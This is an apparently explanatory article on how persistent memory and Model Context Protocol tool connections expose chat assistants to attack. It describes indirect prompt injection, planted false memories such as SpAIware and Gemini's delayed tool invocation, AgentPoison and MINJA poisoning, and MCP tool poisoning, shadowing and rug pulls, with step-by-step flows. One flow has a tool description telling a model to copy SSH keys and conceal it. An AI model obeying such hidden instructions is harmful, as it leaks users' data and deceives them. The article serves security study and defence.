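# Persistent memory and Model Context Protocol connections as attack surfaces in chat assistants

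## Chat assistants before and after memory and tool connections

A chat assistant is a program that uses a large language model to reply to a person's typed messages. The model has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the most familiar chat assistants. Early versions did little more than exchange text. They could not open a mailbox, and they kept nothing from one conversation to the next. Since 2024 the companies have added persistent memory, which lets an assistant store information about a user and use it in later conversations. They have also connected the assistants to mail, files, calendars and code, in many cases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data.

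A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can put something in or get something out. Memory and outside connections both add such points, and each makes the other more useful to an attacker.

### When every conversation started from nothing

To produce a reply, the application gives the model one block of text, held in a space called the context window. The block contains the system prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs the assistant), the conversation so far, and anything the user has pasted or attached. The model receives nothing else about the session. Answering also does not change the model's trained parameters, so a new conversation starts with only the system prompt.

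Before chat assistants had persistent memory and tool connections, people assessing their security had good reasons to worry less. Only the company and the user supplied text to the model. Its output went to a screen, where a person had to read it before it could have any effect. A conversation that went wrong ended when the user closed it, and a user who talked the model into misbehaving affected only that conversation.

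Early research on attacks assumed this arrangement. Prompt injection, a term from 2022, means giving a model text that overrides its developer's instructions. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, observed that people had mostly used it against models they were using themselves, either their own copy or a public one such as ChatGPT, to get past content restrictions or extract the system prompt.

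Even then, containment was incomplete. Greshake and colleagues pointed to an exploit in which a website adds a hidden instruction to text that a visitor copies and then pastes into ChatGPT. A reply could also contain a link that the user might click. But both routes required the user to do something manually, and neither lasted beyond the conversation.

### Instructions hidden in what the assistant reads

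The low-risk view began to fail once assistants could fetch text for themselves. Greshake and colleagues named the resulting attack indirect prompt injection. The attacker, who never interacts with the assistant, hides instructions in content it reads, such as a web page or email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a job applicant who puts invisible text in a CV telling the reader to approve the candidate. The recruiter's system passes the CV to a model for scoring, and the model approves the candidate.

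In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote a piece to correct the comparison many security professionals make between prompt injection and SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and for years attackers could type SQL commands into a web form and have the database run them. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values separately so that the database engine can never treat a value as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from a single sequence of tokens, and it processes the user's instructions and text from a stranger's web page in the same way.

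Developers can mark which passages are data and train a model to prioritise its user's instructions. David C describes these measures as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that does not contain it, and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. This argument is based on how current models work, and it does not rule out attacks becoming rare. But a model that resists nearly every attack could still treat data as instructions, which a database using parameterised queries cannot do. David C advises designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

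Greshake and colleagues tested the idea in two settings. They built a mock chat application, mainly on the model GPT-4, with tools to search, fetch a web address, read and send email, read an address book, and write to a small memory. Every tool returned prepared content, so nothing could reach a real system. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open from a browser sidebar. For that test, they hid instructions in parts of a page that visitors do not see. The hidden instructions steered the model in both settings, and in most cases it kept following them for the rest of the session. Bing Chat's filters blocked some requests when a user typed them but let the same requests through when they came from a page.

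One of these demonstrations targeted memory in early 2023, more than a year before ChatGPT had a memory of its own. A hostile text led the model to store part of the attack in the mock application's memory. The researchers then reset the assistant, and it behaved normally. When the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, the instructions re-entered the context and the model followed them again. The payload was harmless (the model started talking like a pirate), and the user had to ask for the memory explicitly. The paper gives worked examples without success rates, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

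Most of the harm in later attacks comes through exfiltration, which means sending a user's data to an attacker. It requires private data in the model's context and a channel leading out. Even an assistant that can only fetch web pages has such a channel, because a hidden instruction can make it request an address on the attacker's server that contains the user's data, which the server then logs. Where no tool is available, the model can try to get the user to send the data. In one Bing Chat session, Greshake and colleagues played a journalist who had asked about the weather. The assistant drew out the journalist's name in conversation, then offered a link to an exclusive website along with a code it had generated from the name. The injected instructions were to be persuasive and avoid raising suspicion, but they didn't specify a method.

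### How assistants remember

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe a memory system with two short formulas. Let *M* be the store of memories and *U* the input to the current conversation. A writing mechanism *W* selects what to keep, and the store becomes

*M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)*

that is, the old memories plus whatever *W* has added. In a later conversation with input *U′*, a retrieval mechanism *R* picks out memories and the model *G* produces its answer *y* from the new input and those memories together:

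*y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))*

The weak point is in *U*. It includes the user's question and also any document that comes with it, and somebody else may have written the document. A stranger's words are therefore among the material from which *W* selects. (The formula only ever adds to the store. Real products also revise and delete.)

Designs differ in what plays the part of *W* and *R*.

| Design | Who writes | What the store holds | When it returns to the context |
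|---|---|---|---|
| Saved entries | The assistant's own model, by calling a memory tool during the chat | Short statements about the user | Often at the start of every chat |
| Summary of past chats | A background process that reads the chat history | A digest that the process keeps rewriting | At the start of a chat, or when it seems relevant |
| Retrieval | Nobody new, if the search covers the old chats themselves | Old chats or entries, indexed for search | When a search matches the new message |
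| Separate memory manager | A second program that watches the conversation | Facts that this program extracts | Commonly through a similarity search |

ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, consisted of saved entries. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, the model wrote these entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The security company Tenable found from ChatGPT's system prompt that a tool named "bio" writes the entries and that the application appends them to the system prompt of later conversations. This helps an attacker because the model decides what to save just after reading an untrusted document, and the saved entry then sits next to OpenAI's own instructions.

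Memory summaries are written outside the conversation. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads across many chats and summarizes information about the user without being asked to remember it. The June 2026 version became the basis of the whole memory system. It also updates its summaries, so that a planned trip is recorded as a past one after the date goes by. OpenAI adopted this approach because saved entries went stale and missed whatever the user had not asked the assistant to note. The security drawback is that there may be no single moment when a memory appears and the user could object to it.

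A retrieval system returns stored text only when something in the new conversation triggers it. An earlier version of Claude's memory worked this way over raw chat history. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude to list its tools and found one for searching past conversations. Many systems search by meaning instead of exact words. Software converts each stored text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same with the new message and returns the entries whose lists point in the most similar direction, as measured by cosine similarity, so an entry about flight bookings stays out of a conversation about soup. This limits an attacker only slightly, because the attacker can phrase a false memory to resemble questions the user is likely to ask. Pulipaka and colleagues automated this rewording without access to the user's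 memory store.

A separate memory manager, such as the Mem0 software that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, reviews each exchange and decides what to keep, instead of leaving that decision to the assistant's model. If the assistant has read a hostile page, the manager also reads a conversation containing hostile text, so this separation may be less safe than it looks. The manager often works with a delay, so a check that runs during the conversation does not cover what the manager stores afterwards.

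### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

Pulipaka and colleagues classify ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as assistants whose own model writes to memory through a tool. That describes ChatGPT's saved entries well but is less accurate for the newer ChatGPT, where a background process now does much of the writing.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company's help page as of October 2026, describes two versions of memory. "Improved memory" keeps a continually updated summary, while the older version keeps a list of saved entries, which some users can switch back to. Memory can draw on past chats, saved entries, custom instructions, uploaded files and, depending on plan and region, content from connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT searches this material only when the context is likely to improve its answer. It may also use remembered details to word a web search, so personal information can leave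 the conversation in a search query even without an attack.

ChatGPT can show a list of sources under a personalised reply, which gives the user a partial record of where a memory came from (its provenance). OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor behind a response and that the summary page may omit details. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and disconnecting an app does not remove conversations that already used its content.

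Claude's memory has moved in the opposite direction, from summaries to separate entries. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as of August 2026, describes memory as individual topics that Claude saves during chats, either on its own initiative or on request. The older system, which some enterprise customers still have, wrote a summary every 24 hours and added it to each new conversation outside a project. Users on paid plans can also have Claude search past chats, and each search appears in the conversation as a tool call. Memory is on by default for individual accounts, and users can read, edit or delete every topic. Anthropic excludes some information from memory, including government ID numbers and financial account numbers.

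Claude's redesign affects recovery from an attack. Deleting a conversation used to remove it from the summary, but now the entries that came from it remain until the user deletes them individually. Claude also shares its memory with Cowork, Anthropic's product for handing Claude longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. Something Claude remembered from a casual conversation can therefore be in its memory while it works on a task.

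Gemini combines notes from the user with retrieval. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that users can type in facts for Gemini to keep or ask it during a chat to remember something. In January 2026 Google added Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on the user's Google apps, including email and photos. Google also lists YouTube history and saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping as sources. Android Authority (2026) reported that Gemini retrieves only the most relevant pieces when it needs them. Connecting apps is optional, and users can switch the feature off for a single chat.

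The distinction between memory and connections has largely disappeared in ChatGPT and Gemini. An email in a linked account can shape a reply much as a remembered preference does, and anyone who knows the user's address can send one.

### What happens in an MCP connection

A connector is a link between an assistant and a user's account on another service. Developers used to custom-build each one. OpenAI's function calling and ChatGPT plugins, both from 2023, let a model use outside software, but they tied developers to one company's format. Connecting *N* applications to *M* services took roughly *N × M* separate integrations. Two Anthropic engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, created MCP so that each application and service would need to implement one standard once.

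MCP spread quickly, including to Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google DeepMind announced support the following month. In September 2025 OpenAI opened ChatGPT to third-party MCP connections. Anthropic gave the standard to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation that December. By mid-2026 developers had reportedly put more than 10,000 MCP servers into production and were downloading the protocol's software kits over 97 million times a month. Automated build systems account for an unknown share of those downloads, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people use MCP.

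An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an assistant. It may run on the user's own computer or on someone else's. The assistant application, which the protocol calls the host, creates a separate MCP client to communicate with each server. For example, a user who has connected a mail server and a calendar server might ask the assistant to find the plumber's invoice and note when payment is due.

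1. Each client asks its server which tools it offers. The server returns a list with a name, a description in ordinary language and the expected format of a request for every tool. The mail server might offer one tool to search messages and another to send them.
2. The host places these lists in the model's context. The model knows about the tools only what the descriptions tell it, and whoever runs the server wrote the descriptions.
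3. The model writes a proposed call: the name of the mail search tool, with "plumber invoice" as the search term. This is still only text. The model has not touched the mailbox.
4. The host may show the proposed call to the user and ask for approval. Whether it does depends on the application, the tool and the user's settings.
5. The client sends the call to the server, which searches the mailbox and returns the matching messages.
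6. The host adds the result to the conversation as more text. The model reads the invoice, finds the date, and proposes another call, this time to the calendar.

The user typed one sentence, but by the end the model's context also contains text from two server operators (step 2) and from everyone whose email matched the search (step 6). An email in the results or a tool description can carry an indirect prompt injection, and the tool description reaches the model before any tool has run. A July 2026 revision removed the protocol's own session tracking, but outside text still enters the model's context whenever an assistant uses a tool.

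A person can intervene at step 4, but how much protection this gives depends on what the person can see. The request shows the tool's name and perhaps its inputs, but not why the model proposed the call. A user who has asked for help with mail will find a request to search mail reasonable, whichever text in the context prompted it.

### What an attacker gains

Memory changes how long an injection lasts. Pulipaka and colleagues note that in an assistant without memory, a malicious page typically affects only the conversation in which it is read. With memory, one exposure can influence many later conversations, even though the page no longer appears in them and the attacker does nothing more. Closing the window does not end this influence. The user has to find the bad entry and recognise it as false, and an entry that states an ordinary preference may not look suspicious.

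Connections change which data and actions an injection can reach. David C describes the maximum impact of a prompt injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the same tools. For a chat assistant without tools, that was a misleading paragraph, but an assistant that can read and send mail could send the contents of the mailbox elsewhere, and perhaps do more. In another mock-up test by Greshake and colleagues, a hostile email led the assistant to look through the user's address book and forward the email to the people in it, where other assistants might read it.

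The number of people who write what the model reads has also grown. It used to be only the company and the user. Now it also includes people neither of them chose, such as people who write web pages, send emails, share files, contribute to code repositories or operate MCP servers. Few of them are hostile, but an attacker needs only one of these roles. The attack that Pulipaka and colleagues study assumes no access to the model, the system prompt or the memory store. The attacker controls a document and waits for somebody to open it with an assistant.

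These gains multiply when an assistant has both features. One of the false memories that Pulipaka and colleagues describe records that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular web address. This memory would at worst produce an odd suggestion from an assistant that can only chat. But an assistant that can access and upload the user's files could act on it the next time the user asks for an export. The memory may go unnoticed until then, possibly weeks after anyone last looked at the document it came from.

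## 2024 to early 2025: false memories planted in ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory on February 13, 2024, with a small share of its free and paying users. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a parent who mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish but doesn't ask ChatGPT to save the detail. When she later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat without being asked to use what she had said.

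VentureBeat reported that the April launch gave memory to all paid Plus subscribers except those in Europe and South Korea. OpenAI opened it to free users in September. Memory was on unless the user switched it off. Users could read and delete the saved entries, or start a temporary chat that neither used memory nor added to it. OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked it to.

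Willison (2024) published the description of the memory tool, "bio", a day after the announcement and called the design delightfully simple. The description he quoted instructed the model to write whatever information it wanted to remember, with no condition on where the information came from.

### A document, an image and a web page

In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested whether a stranger's text could make ChatGPT use this tool. *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes three ways it could.

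ChatGPT had just become able to open files in Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive. Rehberger put a list of false facts in a Google Doc, with instructions to remember them, and then referred to the document in a conversation. ChatGPT saved each item as a separate memory and drew on them in a new conversation. The false facts were that the user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and believed the Earth was flat, according to the Ars Technica report excerpted in Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity*. An uploaded image containing instructions had the same effect, and was the first version he got working.

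Planting memories through web pages was harder. ChatGPT fetched Rehberger's test page but did not call the memory tool. He at first suspected that OpenAI had built a control that disabled tools once untrusted text entered a conversation, but further tests ruled this out. When the page asked for a picture as well as a memory, ChatGPT sometimes produced both. An instruction that took effect only after a later message from the user also occasionally worked. Rehberger guessed that a second model was checking the text for instructions, a protection that can fail when the attacker words the page differently.

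Rehberger counted only a few successes with web pages and gave no success rate for any of the routes. He also noted that ChatGPT sometimes called tools for no apparent reason, though chance can hardly explain a conversation in which every item on a planted list became a memory. He used injection to create dozens of memories at once, and found that a simple injection could also delete everything ChatGPT had saved about the user. The main sign of either change was a "Memory updated" notice at the top of the reply, which the user could click to see what had changed.

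### "Model safety" or security

Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI, which closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not treat it as a security vulnerability. He wrote that he would like to understand the reasoning. He considered it a security problem, whatever the model's part in it, because a document that can add to or erase a user's stored profile compromises the integrity of the user's data.

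OpenAI had some reason to classify the report as a model problem, since the model followed instructions it should have ignored. But Rehberger's recommendations could be carried out with ordinary software around the model. He suggested that ChatGPT stop calling tools automatically once outside text had entered the chat, ask the user before deleting all memories, and limit how many it could save at once. Classifying the report as a model problem made these measures easier to overlook.

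The classification also seems to have affected what OpenAI fixed. In June Rehberger submitted a second report showing that a planted memory could send the user's conversations to a server he controlled. OpenAI blocked this theft in September but did not fix the memory writing he had reported in May.

### An old way out: the image address

The second attack relied on a weakness that Rehberger had reported to OpenAI in April 2023, before ChatGPT had memory. ChatGPT could include an image in a reply by writing its web address, and the user's app would fetch the image automatically. An injected instruction could make ChatGPT put the user's data in an image address on the attacker's server, and the app would send the data there without the user clicking anything. Willison (2023) explained that the model could first encode the data so that it looked like meaningless characters.

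OpenAI responded in December 2023 with a check called url_safe. Before displaying an image, the app checks with an OpenAI service whether the address is safe, instead of blocking all images from outside servers. Willison found this solution a bit weird. Rehberger noticed the change the day after he had demonstrated the theft to an audience, with a consenting victim. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, he called the fix imperfect but a step in the right direction.

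The service could check an address only if the app sent it, and at first only the web version of ChatGPT did so, not the iPhone app. Rehberger warned about this in December 2023, but the macOS and Android apps that OpenAI released in 2024 also lacked the check.

### SpAIware

Rehberger attacked ChatGPT's macOS app by combining the unchecked image address with a planted memory, and named the attack SpAIware. The full account, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, appeared on Embrace The Red in September 2024.

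1. The user asks ChatGPT to look at a web page or document that the attacker has prepared.
2. Hidden text on the page leads the model to call the memory tool. The saved entry is an instruction to include an image in every future reply, with the conversation's text in the image's address.
3. The user finishes and later opens a new conversation about something else. ChatGPT adds the saved memories to the context, including the attacker's instruction.
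4. The user types a message. The model answers it and also writes an image address on the attacker's server, containing what the user has typed and what ChatGPT has replied.
5. The macOS app fetches the image without asking whether the address is safe. The attacker's server records the request and can return an invisible image, so the reply looks normal.

The last two steps repeat with each message, in every new conversation, until the user finds and deletes the memory. *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (Schneier, 2024) described the result as a verbatim copy of everything the user and ChatGPT wrote.

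The attack affected one person's account at a time, since ChatGPT does not add one user's saved memories to another user's chats. Rehberger showed the whole attack on video. His original page stopped working sometime in July, but he found another wording that worked. So OpenAI's changes to the model, or something else, could interrupt the attack for a while, but nobody outside the company knew how often a given page would succeed. Rehberger also noted that an attacker could in principle use the connection in both directions, sending new instructions to the planted memory.

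### What the September fix closed

OpenAI fixed the image weakness in version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app, about 17 months after Rehberger first reported it. The fix stopped the app from sending conversations to an outside server through images, as The Hacker News also reported.

A web page or document could still make ChatGPT save a memory. Rehberger said so on Embrace The Red and advised users to review their saved memories regularly. An attacker could no longer collect a copy of each chat this way, but could still plant a false fact, a bias towards some product or bad advice. An instruction to send data out could also stay in memory, with no effect until someone found another way to get the data out. OpenAI had made memory available to free users that same month, so the number of people exposed to these attacks was growing.

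Rehberger noted that an attacker could still leak some information past url_safe. On December 10, 2024, Tenable (2025) reported another way around the check to OpenAI, and wrote in its advisory that OpenAI had not yet deployed a solution. Tenable also acknowledged similar research that Rehberger had presented at Black Hat Europe that year.

Blocking the route by which data could leave was still worthwhile because it removed the most damaging use of a planted memory, and software can check a destination address more reliably than a model can assess untrusted text. But this kind of fix has to cover every app and every route out, including any the company adds later. Blocking unwanted memories would have protected the user wherever the data might go.

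### Gemini and the instruction that waits for a reply

Google had already built a control like the one Rehberger first suspected ChatGPT had but did not find. In November 2023, he tested Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini, by giving it content with hidden instructions. The instructions could make it search for flights, hotels and videos, but it would not open the user's email or documents in the same turn (one user message and the reply to it). Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes how he got around this. He sent an email whose hidden text told Gemini to find a document about cats in the user's Google Drive the next time the user made a request. Gemini did nothing unusual when it read the email, but it fetched the document when the user asked something else.

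Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation. Google's rule blocked the sensitive tool only during the turn in which the untrusted text arrived. The text stayed in the conversation, and the tool was no longer blocked once the user sent another message.

Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue. It had already stopped Gemini from leaking data through image addresses, and according to Techzine it took no further steps against the delayed instruction because there was no longer a known way to get the data out. Rehberger had warned that the technique would become more serious if Google gave Gemini tools that could write information as well as read it, and memory was such a tool.

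By late 2024, Gemini Advanced subscribers could have Gemini save facts about them, and Rehberger bought a month's subscription to test the feature. In February 2025 he published an attack in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. It used a document about Albert Einstein, with hidden instructions at the top that told Gemini how to end its summary. When the user uploaded the document and asked for a summary, Gemini gave a normal one, followed by an instruction to save several false facts if the user gave one of a few short answers. Gemini then offered to tell the user more about Einstein.

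When the user answered "yes", Gemini treated the reply as permission to carry out the instruction and saved the false facts, including that the user was 102 years old. The trigger words also included "no", so the attack was designed to work even if the user declined the offer. When Rehberger asked Gemini for his age in a later test, it gave the false age.

The user had two chances to notice the attack. The conditional instruction appeared in the summary, where a careful reader could have seen it, though Rehberger expected this safeguard to become less useful as models produced longer replies. Gemini also displayed a notice with a link to the saved information, but only after it had saved the false facts. Rehberger recommended that Gemini ask for confirmation before saving anything, and before using any sensitive tool once untrusted text was in the conversation, however many turns had passed.

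Rehberger had reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024. Google rated it an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact, but did not rule out a fix by the product team. Rehberger agreed that the attack resembled phishing, since the user has to open a hostile document and then keep talking to Gemini, but he thought getting the user to reply was probably not difficult. He also argued that the attack could have a significant effect on an individual even if it reached few people.

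The low rating was reasonable for an attack that planted a false age, when only the minority of users who paid had access to the assistant's memory feature. It was less convincing as a rating of the technique, because the harm depends on what the assistant can later do with the memory. Nassi, Cohen and Yair later included permanent memory poisoning in a set of Gemini attacks that began with emails, calendar invitations and shared documents.

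### AgentPoison: a poisoned record and a trigger

Rehberger had shown that memory poisoning was possible in products people used, but he had not measured how often it worked. Academic researchers produced the first success rates, mostly by testing agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. Many agents store records of earlier tasks and retrieve the most similar ones for each new request. The model then imitates these records as worked examples. A false record therefore teaches the model a wrong procedure, whereas Rehberger's planted entries were mostly false statements about a person.

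In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who could add records to the agent's memory or knowledge base and had full access to the software that produces the embeddings. Each poisoned record contained a short trigger phrase and a harmful example, such as a driving agent stopping suddenly. The attack was designed so that a request containing the trigger would retrieve the poisoned records and lead the model to copy the harmful action, while other requests would work normally.

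The difficulty is to find a phrase that reliably retrieves the right records. The researchers treated this as an optimisation problem over possible triggers *x*:

*minimise uniqueness loss(x) + λ · compactness loss(x)*

The uniqueness loss falls as requests containing the trigger move away from ordinary requests in the embedding space. The compactness loss, weighted by the constant λ, falls as the requests containing the trigger move closer to each other. Minimizing both losses places these requests in their own small region, where the poisoned records are the nearest neighbours. The retrieved records must also be likely to produce the harmful action, and the trigger phrase must read naturally enough to escape notice. The program replaces one token of the trigger at a time and keeps the changes that help.

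Chen and colleagues tested the attack by adding 20 poisoned records to a driving agent with 23,000 stored experiences, 4 to a question-answering agent with 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and 2 to a health-record agent. On average, all the records the agent retrieved were poisoned in 81.2% of tests, and the attack had its intended final effect in 62.6%. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval figure but not the final one. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point.

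Even the 62.6% may overstate what the poisoned memory contributed. In one set of health-record tests of a competing method, every record retrieved was poisoned in 9.4% of cases, but the researchers counted the intended effect in 45.8%. Partly poisoned retrievals may explain some of this gap, but the final figure does not isolate memory's influence. The health-record agent also began with only four stored experiences. Almost every attack worked against a memory that small, so the researchers added 700 more experiences to make the test harder.

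### MINJA: poisoning memory by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that removes the need to write to the memory store directly. The attacker sends only questions that any user could send. The attack assumes that all users of the agent share one memory.

Suppose an attacker wants a question about patient A to return patient B's records. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a note, which the researchers call an indication prompt, claiming that A's data has moved to B's file. The agent begins its reasoning with a bridging step, a sentence that redirects the search from A to B, and stores the question and reasoning together. The attacker then asks again with a shorter note, and the agent can also retrieve its earlier reasoning and copy the redirection. After several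 rounds of this progressive shortening, the note is gone, and memory contains a normal question about A with reasoning that looks up B. When another user asks about A, the agent retrieves that record as an example to follow.

Dong and colleagues measured how often the agent produced and stored the malicious reasoning, and how often a victim's later questions triggered it.

| Agent's task | Model | Successful injections | Attack success rate |
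|---|---|---|---|
| Finding patient records | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Finding medication data | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The average success rate was 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for the attack. Bad records therefore almost always got into memory, but their later effect varied with the task and with what else was in memory. As the researchers raised the number of unrelated questions from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% in the patient-record test but stayed above 80% in the medication and shopping tests.

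In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a health-record agent and found a much steeper fall in its success rate. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of tests on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six ordinary records, two of them about the targeted patient, success dropped to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama. The Llama agent still accepted nearly all the malicious records, but it followed the correct examples instead.

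The two results are compatible. Sunil and colleagues used one pair of patients and two attack questions, compared with 15 questions per pair in the original study. Their agent also compared texts letter by letter, which favours genuine records that mention only the targeted patient. Still, the re-test makes MINJA's main numbers a poor guide to how well the attack works on a memory that has been in use for some time.

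### Why these attackers do not resemble a stranger with a document

An outsider cannot add records directly to someone's ChatGPT or Gemini memory, as AgentPoison requires, or easily get that person to include an odd trigger phrase in a question. Not knowing the embedder is less of an obstacle, since Chen and colleagues found that their triggers often worked on embedders they had not optimised for. But in 2024 ChatGPT added its saved entries to later conversations whether or not the user's question resembled them, so an attacker who planted a false memory there needed neither a trigger nor knowledge of the embedder to have it retrieved.

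MINJA assumes that users share one memory, which fits a hospital where all staff use one agent but not a consumer assistant with a separate memory for each account. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of users sharing their memories. According to OpenAI's own description, that setting controls whether the company may use a person's content to train its models. It does not place one user's saved entries in another user's chat. The researchers also suggest that an attacker could hijack an account, but anyone who does that can already read the victim's conversations and change the memories by hand.

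Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) call both attack models impractical against a personal assistant for these reasons in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. They argue that a realistic attacker has neither the user's password nor access to the memory store, and so has to send something the assistant will read, such as an email. Rehberger's attacks required only this. Later researchers assumed this weaker attacker in their tests, and Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found in *MemoryDojo* that all five memory systems they tested were still susceptible.

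## 2024 to 2026: MCP and poisoned tool descriptions

Rehberger's attacks on memory worked only if someone opened a hostile document with the assistant. An attacker who runs an MCP server does not need this step, because once a user has connected the server, its tool descriptions are already in the model's context when the user types a question. MCP does not stop the server's author from adding instructions to those descriptions.

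The user must connect the server first, but a client has no built-in way to verify who wrote it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) pointed out in *ETDI* that anyone can copy a trusted tool's name and description and claim to be its publisher.

### A calculator that collects private files

Invariant Labs, a company that develops security software for AI agents, gave tool poisoning its name in *MCP Security Notification*, published on April 1, 2025. Its main example was a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's parameters, or inputs, are the two numbers and a piece of text labelled "sidenote", which addition does not need but the attacker uses to hold stolen data.

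Invariant Labs ran the attack on Cursor, an application for writing software with the help of a language model.

1. The user, who has already connected the malicious server, asks Cursor to add two numbers.
2. The model has the tool's full description in its context. The description begins by stating that the tool adds two numbers. A longer passage then claims that the tool will fail unless the model first reads two files and copies their contents into the side note. One file holds Cursor's MCP settings, which often include credentials for the user's other servers. The other is an SSH private key, which can give whoever has it access to other computers.
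3. The model opens both files, using the file access it already has for programming work. The hidden passage also directs it to keep quiet about the files and give the user a detailed explanation of how addition works.
4. Cursor asks the user to approve a call to the addition tool. The window shows a simplified name for the tool. Even when the user expands the window, it does not show the full contents of the side note.
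5. The user approves, and the client sends the numbers and the side note to the server, which returns the correct sum.

If the server runs on the user's computer, its code still has to send the files to the attacker. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) includes a simplified version of the tool with a line that does this.

The attacker did not have to break into any of the software. Cursor asked for permission as it should have, and the user had good reason to approve, having just asked it to add numbers. The approval window gave little protection because it did not show the one input that mattered.

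Invariant Labs wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and other major providers were also susceptible, but the experiments it described used Cursor. The company also sells protection against this kind of attack, which is a reason for caution about its broader claims. However, it published enough detail for other researchers to repeat the demonstration, and some later did.

### Tools that do harm without running

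In the calculator attack, the user asked for the malicious tool. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs showed that an attack could work without the malicious tool running.

Tool descriptions from different servers share one context, and the application does not confine a description to its own tool, so an attacker can use one to make claims about a tool on another server. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and to a malicious server with another addition tool. The addition tool's description included the claim that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address, with the real recipient named in the body. When the user asked Cursor to email a specific recipient, Cursor sent the message to the attacker's address instead.

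This is tool shadowing, in which a description from one server changes how the model uses another server's tools. The addition tool never ran, so the user had no reason to think about it. Cursor's log showed a call to the trusted mail tool, and the changed recipient was visible only in that call's inputs.

Shadowing also makes it less useful to judge each server by what it can do. When a harmless-looking server that only adds numbers is connected alongside one that can read a mailbox, the addition tool's author can influence what happens to the mail without having access to it.

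### The WhatsApp demonstration and the rug pull

On April 7, 2025, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* showed how an attacker could change a tool's description after a user had read and approved it, a tactic called a rug pull.

The demonstration began with an assistant connected to a trusted WhatsApp server, which could list the user's chats and send messages. The user then added a second server with a tool that supplied a random fact of the day. The tool had a harmless one-sentence description and worked as described.

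The second time the server started, it supplied a different description for the same tool. The new description claimed that outgoing WhatsApp messages had to go through a proxy number, which belonged to the attacker, and include the user's recent chats so that the proxy could confirm the user's identity. When the user next asked the assistant to send a message, the model changed the recipient and added the chat history without needing to call the fact tool.

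Cursor still displayed an approval window before sending the message, but a user could easily have missed two signs of the attack. The recipient appeared as a bare phone number, which few people would check if they normally choose contacts by name. The message seemed to say only "Hi" because the attacker had used the tool description to make the model put a long run of spaces before the stolen chats. The spaces pushed the chats out of view to the right, and Cursor hid the scrollbar.

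WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent the attack, since the assistant was using the account with the user's permission. Running the malicious server in an isolated environment would not have prevented it either, because the server's code did nothing harmful and the attack depended entirely on the model following the tool description. A server that changes its description only at certain times or for certain users would also be hard for an investigator to catch.

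Invariant Labs found that some clients showed users a tool's description at first but did not notify them when it changed. The protocol lets a server announce that its tool list has changed so that the client can fetch the new one. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) notes that this announcement is meant to update the client's copy and does not require the client to ask the user again. Rashidi reproduced the rug pull with a file-listing tool, and the protocol did not force a new approval. Willison considered this part of the problem preventable, because a client can compare each description with the one the user approved.

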